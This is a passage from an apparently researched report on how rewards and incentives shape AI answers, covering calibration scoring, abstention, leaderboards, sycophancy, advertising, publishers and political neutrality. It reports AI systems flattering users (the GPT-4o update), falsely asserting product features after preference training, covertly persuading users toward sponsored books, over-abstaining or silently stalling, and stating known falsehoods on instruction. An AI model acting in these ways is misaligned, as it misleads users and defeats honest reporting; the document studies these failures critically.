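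Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, in case they couldn't estimate it themselves, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold. Larger models may do better. An open-rubric test needs to use several thresholds and check that the same model responds to them, because a high abstention rate at one threshold could just mean that the prompt made it easy to write "I abstain".

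### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can ask a model to state how confident it is in its answer, and reward it for both a correct answer and accurate confidence, instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. This needs a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A familiar example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

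Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model one point for a correct answer and subtract its Brier score. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the reward is −q². The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

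The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and otherwise lowers the reward. The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence. Its expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also does best by giving its most probable answer. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

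The point for correctness is needed because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the point doesn't prevent this with every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, another standard choice, the penalty for confident errors has no limit. If that score replaces the Brier score, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence can expect about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

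The Brier reward can be derived from the penalty rule. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) rescale the penalty rule so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, and assume that the model answers whenever its stated confidence is at least t. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly Damani and colleagues' Brier reward, so training on that reward in effect trains the model for every level of stakes at once.

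Damani and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The model therefore had to detect when evidence was missing, much as a chatbot with retrieval must when a search fails. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

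| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model's confidence became much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reflect on its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

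### Training for a threshold the user chooses

When a model states its confidence, someone must still decide whether 70% is good enough. Researchers have also tried to train a single model to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold given in the prompt. The attempt in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) failed because the model abstained at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

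He and colleagues traced the failure to how the training algorithm adjusts rewards. The model produces several answers to each question, and the algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose half the answers are right and half wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. At t = 0.9 the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

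He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training so that the largest penalties would not outweigh everything else. After these changes, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their small model's abstention rate across eight tests from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%.

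That is real control, but 81% is below the requested 90%. The shortfall was much larger for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, even the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. It could answer few of these questions correctly and often failed to identify the ones it couldn't, so someone who asked for 90% reliability could be badly misled.

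### What does abstention cost?

GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA give a rough idea of how many right answers a model loses by not guessing. When the researchers told it to guess, its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra guesses were right about 9% of the time, and few users would miss them. On competition mathematics problems, He and colleagues likewise found that raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, at least at first.

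As the confidence threshold rises, the model withholds more answers that would probably have been right. At t = 0.9, a perfectly calibrated model withholds an answer that has an 85% chance of being right. That makes sense for a drug dose but would be irritating for the year a film came out. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so the operator would have to choose one or the model would have to estimate the stakes.

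How a model abstains matters too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, in situations where they should have held back. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent took no harmful action but never said that anything was wrong. The test counts this as a failure because "a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on". Giving it full credit would have raised one model's score by 24 percentage points. Similarly, a chatbot that can't find this month's rent figures should say which figures are missing and who publishes them, but a reward that treats all abstentions alike doesn't teach it to do that.

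### Questions with no answer key

All these methods need someone to mark answers right or wrong, which nobody can do for a question like "Should the city have rent control?" If a developer treated the raters' majority opinion as the correct answer, the Brier reward would train the model to predict what raters think. The model might become very well calibrated about its raters' opinions without getting better at helping a user weigh the competing interests.

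Questions about evidence are more promising, because a developer can break them into parts that have answers. For example, "Does rent control lower rents?" can be split into questions about what particular studies found, in which cities and for which flats. Training a model on those questions could discourage it from overstating the evidence. But a model can be calibrated about what studies found and still be wrong about rents if the studies share a flaw. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training models with fixed penalties for wrong answers, but leaves questions whose answers can't be checked exactly to future work.

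### Have leaderboards changed?

Benchmarks have begun to penalise wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that does this. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67.

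Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also publishes a widely followed overall ranking of models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the ranking counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, instead of using the net score. Four other tests, which together make up 45%, count only correct first attempts. A developer who wants to climb the ranking therefore still has much more to gain from right answers than from admitting doubt.

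Rewarding a low hallucination rate can also penalize a model for answering correctly. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.2's scores imply roughly 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions per 100 questions, which gives a rate of 12/21, or 57%. If the model correctly answered one of the 9 questions it skipped, its rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, and its total under the ranking's weights would fall slightly. A model can also get a low rate by declining most questions, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest. The penalty rule has neither problem, because each right answer adds a point and each abstention earns nothing.

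### From short facts to long answers

Both Damani and colleagues and He and colleagues trained their models on questions with short, checkable answers. People often ask AI information sources for several paragraphs, and there is little evidence that calibration carries over to answers of that length. Even between short tasks, much of the calibration is lost. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

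Moon found a similar weakness in a method that works outside the model. The method asks the model whether its answer is true, uses questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and withholds the answer if that probability is below the threshold t. When Moon set up the method with one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, it scored worse than abstaining on every question would have.

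Expressing doubt is harder in a long answer, because it contains many claims. In the NewsBench test, about 59% of Claude's answers contained no false claim, so that would be an accurate confidence figure for one of those answers as a whole. But the reader wouldn't know from that figure which sentence to doubt.

A developer could instead score each claim separately, so that abstaining would mean leaving out a doubtful claim. But a penalty for false claims and none for omissions would favour short, safe answers, and Google's health overviews already lost far more accuracy points through missing content than through errors. The score would therefore also have to credit what a good answer needs to include, as HealthBench does with lists written by physicians. Writing those lists takes much more work than marking a birthday right or wrong.

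## What do users, advertisers, publishers and governments reward?

Even a good scoring rule won't change much if a developer does better by ignoring it. AI companies need users who come back and someone to pay for the answers. They also need fresh facts, which come largely from publishers, and they want governments as customers. Each of these groups influences the answers, but not always towards accuracy.

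### Users and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to how the company combines rewards. Late in training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

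Here is an invented example of how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four-tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody told it to flatter.

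People tend to ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they mostly rate whether the reply seemed good. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But an answer that takes the user's side in a quarrel can get a thumbs-up and make the quarrel worse.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks relied on the same kind of approval. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and has since called that the wrong decision.

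Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the effect of approval under more controlled conditions, using a simulated shop where the customer could see only prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers varied the assistant's information about the cheapest product, which could confirm that it had the feature, confirm that it lacked it, or leave this unknown. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after preference training aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

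When the assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. The rate at which it admitted to lacking the information fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave each option as a measure of what it believed. The training had apparently done little to confuse it about the facts, but it had made its statements depend much less on them. Liang and colleagues call this "bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They measure it with an index:

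Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model asserts that statement. An honest speaker scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to their beliefs scores 1. Teaching a model like this more facts wouldn't make it report them.

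The OECD's *AI Chatbots Prioritize User Satisfaction Over Truth, Leading to Systematic Misinformation*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes this behaviour to ChatGPT and Gemini. The experiment doesn't establish that, because its before-and-after figures come from small Llama models, although the researchers tested some commercial models in other parts of the study. Commercial developers combine user approval with other rewards, so the effect on their products is probably smaller, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that it runs in the same direction.

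After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI addressed the problem more directly. It scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the model's system card. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o.

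Penalising flattery in training is more promising than testing for it afterwards, because it changes what the model learns. But the penalty works only on flattery that the grader recognises. ALIA points out that chatbots may also abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and that remembering earlier conversations may make them more likely to meet a user's expectations. Changing the training reward also cannot stop users from leaving for a more agreeable chatbot.

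### Advertising beside the answer

Advertising in ChatGPT began as a small test in February 2026. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 had used the service by 21 October and puts its reach at 89 countries.

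A billion dollars is still less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI has good reason to want more. Google is under similar pressure with AI Mode, its conversational version of search. Growth in its search revenue slowed for a second quarter in a row, and *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave AI Mode's weaker earnings as one reason. In late October, Google announced that it was expanding AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the US, adding them to follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about laptops, then narrows the search to those under $1,000 and sees ads again. Advertisers in the US can't opt out of these placements, according to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026).

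Both companies say they label ads as sponsored. OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the models and code that handle ads are separate from those that write the answer. One system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, and a language model nominates candidates. After checks for relevance and policy, an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

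OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also barred ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics, and in accounts that seemed to belong to under-18s. During the trial, users on the free plan could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

If the separation between ads and answers works as described, a property company can't pay to make answers about rent control favor its interests. But OpenAI would still have its own interest in long conversations about things people might buy. An operator could act on that interest through training or the system prompt, without any advertiser's involvement, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

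The best evidence on what happens without such a separation comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

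The last column of the table shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
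| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade led to a large increase, which the labels didn't significantly reduce. People may have noticed a book's "Sponsored" label without realising that the chatbot was also arguing for the book.

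The chatbots rarely invented anything outright. They described sponsored books at greater length and attached more caveats to the others. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats or with flatter descriptions of the other books. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. But it suggests that someone checking the chatbots' statements for errors would miss much of the influence.

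The participants weren't just giving in to finish the task. When the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book, those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

The stakes were low, and people might resist more when buying a car. But advertisers would match products to customers instead of sponsoring books at random. The experiment also tested something OpenAI says it doesn't do. OpenAI's current ads are closer to the second row of the table than the third, although they sit below the answer and carry labels.

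That makes separating ads from answers a much more important protection than labelling the ads. It is also why "Sponsored Agents", a new format that people can talk to after clicking on an ad, deserve particular attention. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, describes a test of them. Users know that a business is paying, but the participants who saw warnings and labels knew that too, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book.

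Users can reduce steering toward sponsored options by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged it. Adding a short request for a table to the question largely removed the effect. The best of four such prompts cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table presumably makes it harder to describe one option warmly and skip over the rest. But people have to suspect steering before they think of asking, and in Salvi and colleagues' main persuasion condition only 22.3% noticed any.

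### Publishers and the missing clicks

Earlier browsing data showed that people click less when they see an AI summary, but couldn't show that the summary was the cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual.

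Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times on average, 38% less than the 0.61 average for people when the extension removed it. In searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the overview caused the difference. Averaged over all searches, the difference is roughly one click for every ten searches.

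People who saw overviews didn't search more often, so publishers didn't recover the lost clicks that way. Publishers lost visits in this experiment, but clicks on Google's ads didn't change. Participants without overviews said afterwards that searching was just as easy and the results were just as good. Overviews may still be useful, because satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people learned something true, and two weeks may be too short to notice a small saving of time.

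The study is preliminary, covers only desktop users of the Chrome browser, and measures clicks to websites of all kinds. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, gives figures for British publishers from a study by their trade body, the AOP, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. Visits to premium publishers from other sites fell by 7.1% on average in the first half of 2025. In the accompanying survey, an overview made people 18% less inclined to click.

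The survey also found that about a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and about the same share felt no need when they completely trusted it. A respected newspaper can therefore lose visits because its name makes the AI answer more convincing.

Lost clicks affect accuracy because they reduce the money available for original reporting, which is expensive. Suppose a local reporter spends two weeks in council records and finds that landlords have been ignoring the city's rent cap. An AI summary can give that finding in one sentence. The newspaper then gets no advertising money from people who read only the summary, and no chance to sell them a subscription. If that happens often enough, the paper can't afford the next investigation. ALIA expects local newspapers to suffer most because they have the least money. AI companies would suffer too, because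 future models need human reporting to learn from, and several studies have found that models get worse when they train mainly on the output of other models.

If newspapers cut back or block AI companies' crawlers, more of the free material will come from lobby groups and propaganda sites, which don't need clicks. But a 7.1% fall in visits is far from a collapse, and it doesn't show how much reporting has disappeared or whether AI caused the fall.

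### Paying for reporting in other ways

Licensing is the simplest remedy. An AI company pays a publisher a fee to use its articles. OpenAI agreed to such a deal with News Corp in May 2024, and *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals give publishers income that doesn't depend on clicks. But they favour publishers with large archives and good lawyers, and an AI company has little reason to negotiate with a small newspaper if it can get the same story from someone else's summary. A publisher also receives the same fixed fee whether it spends the money on investigations or dividends.

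Payment per use comes closer to rewarding reporting that people need. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets sites charge AI companies for each page their crawlers collect. This could help small publishers, who wouldn't have to negotiate their own contracts. But an AI company might pay once to crawl a page and then use it in a million answers.

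An AI company could instead pay each time an answer uses a page. In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity announced a scheme that shares subscription revenue with publishers based partly on citations. But Agnoli and colleagues' audit of Google's health overviews suggests that citations are an unreliable record of what an answer used. If payment depended on citations, some money would go to publishers who had contributed nothing. Publishers would also have a reason to write pages that attract citations, whether or not they contain new reporting. Payment per use therefore requires more reliable citations first, preferably checked by an outside auditor.

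Regulators have concentrated on letting publishers refuse the use of their content in AI answers. Agarwal and Sen note that British competition authorities have suggested letting publishers opt out of AI summaries, and that publishers' complaints have reached EU antitrust regulators. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. The worry is that publishers can't easily leave Google, so it could use its power over search to obtain material for AI answers on terms they would otherwise reject.

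An opt-out would strengthen publishers' bargaining position, and it is most useful as a threat that leads to payment. A newspaper that opted out alone might gain very little, because Google could still produce the overview from a competitor's article and readers would still stop at the overview. Agarwal and Sen's experiment didn't measure how many clicks a single publisher would recover, because their extension removed the whole overview. Opt-outs might also make the answers worse. In Stanford's news test, most errors arose when a chatbot failed to find the right page, and that will happen more often if publishers block more good pages.

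### Governments as customers

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. It doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and tells developers not to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

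In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance that puts the principles into contracts. Companies that want to sell language models to agencies must measure political bias and supply documents about how their models work. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the order allows the agency to end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

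There is a reasonable case that the government's neutrality requirement does reward neutrality. Large buyers specify what they want, and a civil servant who asks a chatbot about rent control should get an answer that isn't slanted by the developer's politics. Lee and colleagues found a slant on economic questions, so the government's concern has some basis. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts and test results, which outsiders have usually had to guess at. Developers often use the same underlying model for government and public products, so ordinary users might benefit too. The demand that models acknowledge uncertainty would be welcome under any government.

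The opposing case starts from the order's wording, which names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of ideological dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Researchers study both concepts and disagree about them. A developer who reads the order would learn which side's errors are likely to lose it a contract. The agencies that judge compliance also answer to the president, so a cautious vendor would avoid anything that might annoy the White House, including accurate statements.

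Officials elsewhere have treated unwelcome answers as evidence of bias. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A much more extreme case is the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. ALIA reports that DeepSeek's moderation rules lead it to avoid subjects that could challenge the Communist Party's line and to give answers that follow that line.

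The order's two principles can also conflict. Of the economic findings that Lee and colleagues collected, 58% favoured the side that supports government intervention. A model trained to appear neutral by siding with each camp half the time would get at least 8% of those findings wrong. Whether an agency accepted the uneven result could depend on whether it cared more about truth or about appearances.

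Much therefore depends on who writes the bias test and when. If independent researchers published the questions in advance and applied the same standard to requests from the left and the right, a vendor could pass by being fair, and would still pass after a change of president. If officials decide case by case which answers count as biased, the vendor is rewarded for pleasing a single powerful user, much as a model trained on thumbs-up ratings is rewarded for pleasing many users.

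## What counts as a balanced answer, and can a model be made to give one?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophy and political science to argue that no answer can fully avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. This challenges rules that AI models must be neutral, like the one for US federal agencies, because they assume that a neutral answer exists.

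If a chatbot answers "Should the city have rent control?" by recommending a mild cap as a middle position, it sides with moderates, who are also a party to the dispute. If it refuses to answer, it favours whichever side is already stronger. If it politely sets out both views, it endorses tolerance and civility, which are also values. Nobody could confirm that its answer was neutral, because that would require knowing either all the answer's effects or its designers' true intentions.

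Balance is also hard to achieve in practice because the training text and the raters have their own leanings. A model's word choice is partly random too, so a model that was neutral on average would still give some users a slanted answer.

Much of this applies to newspapers and judges as well, and it doesn't make every answer equally slanted. An answer that states the landlords' case in terms landlords would accept is fairer than one that calls them parasites. Fisher and colleagues agree. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways of approximating it:

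- In a single answer, the model can refuse, offer related facts without answering the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or give a slanted answer with a label that says so.
- Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, whatever it knows about them. The developer could instead match users with models that share their leanings, or publish a description of the system's slant.
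- Across the whole market, people can choose among many models with different slants.

They rate these on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Treating every user alike comes closest, falling short only on user control. But a system can treat everyone alike by giving them all the same slanted answer. Offering related facts can also mislead. In one of their examples, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the reply that the share is currently 30% may sound like an endorsement of that figure.

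### Three ways to measure balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for bias in the wording of individual answers. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that runs from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 reads each answer and marks it down for any of five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
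- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than these older models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, as Fisher and colleagues would have predicted. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

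OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. That total includes conversations unrelated to politics, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The test also leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in the choice of sources.

Some kinds of bias are hard to see in a single answer. A heavily qualified case for rent control may look reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen the same model's confident case against it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) therefore compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair coming from opposing political sides. A model is even-handed if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. Anthropic separately reports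 how often the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses.

A model can write equally fierce essays for tenants and for landlords and still score well on this measure of even-handedness. It can also score well by refusing to write either, which is one reason to report refusals separately.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that the later Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did.

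Anthropic published its prompts, so outsiders can run the test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. The Opus 4.7 score is five points below Anthropic's figure, perhaps because of a different grader or a missing system prompt. Grok's drop from 96% to 53% between versions is too large for the grader alone to explain, since the other American developers' models scored about 90% under the same grader, but the two tests may have set Grok up differently.

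These scores also describe only a model's default behaviour. Anthropic lets companies that build their own products on Claude give it other values and perspectives. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knows to be false when asked to in a system prompt and the harm seems low.

A third approach is to ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that earns as much approval as possible from people who disagree about the issue, and earns it equally from each side. This definition comes from the study of mediation, where mediators stay neutral so that both sides will trust them.

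### Which answer does each rule prefer?

Suppose a user asks whether the city should have rent control. Answer X argues warmly for it and mentions the drawbacks in its last sentence. Answer Y spends one paragraph on the tenants' best arguments and one on the landlords'. Among people on the left, 80% approve of X and 62% approve of Y. Among people on the right, 40% approve of X and 60% approve of Y.

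| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval, raters evenly split | 60% | 61% | Y, barely |
| Total approval, 60% of raters on the left | 64% | 61.2% | X |
| Smallest gap between the sides | 40 points | 2 points | Y |
| Highest approval from the less satisfied side | 40% | 60% | Y |
| OpenAI's five faults | One-sided coverage | No obvious fault | Y |
| Anthropic's paired requests | Depends on the opposite request | Depends on the opposite request | Neither |

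A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings is using a total approval rule. X wins when more than about 53% of the raters are on the left, so the political make-up of a chatbot's users can affect its answers without anyone intending it.

A small gap isn't enough by itself. If 30% of each side approved of a refusal, the gap would be zero. Stray and colleagues therefore begin by discarding every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer does at least as well with both sides and better with one. The answers that survive form what economists call the Pareto frontier. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores, the neutral answer is then

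the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

The refusal is not on the frontier because both sides approve of Y more. Y would not be on it either if someone wrote an answer that 70% of the left and 64% of the right approved of, even though the gap between the two sides would be larger than Y's. If small changes in wording shift approval smoothly, the frontier is an unbroken curve along which one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. The curve then crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, so there is a single best level of equal approval to aim for.

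One objection is that the sides of a real conflict are rarely equal. Stray and colleagues cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argues that treating unequal groups identically preserves the existing order. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that people often disagree about which side has the power. But the argument about minorities doesn't apply in a city with many poor tenants and a few rich landlords, where equal weighting favors the landlords.

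### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Five leading models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other versions, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced version had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the trade-offs.

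The researchers asked 7,434 US participants where they stood on four of the issues and showed them one answer on each, without naming the model. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows average approval, from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement, and how often each kind of answer was the neutral one under the rule above.

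| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Argues the conservative side (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Argues the liberal side (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
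| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Each group's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06, or 8%, lower than its approval of an answer that took its side. The gap was even smaller for the statement "This AI response is fair", which people agreed with almost as much when the answer was balanced as when it took their side. That is encouraging, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

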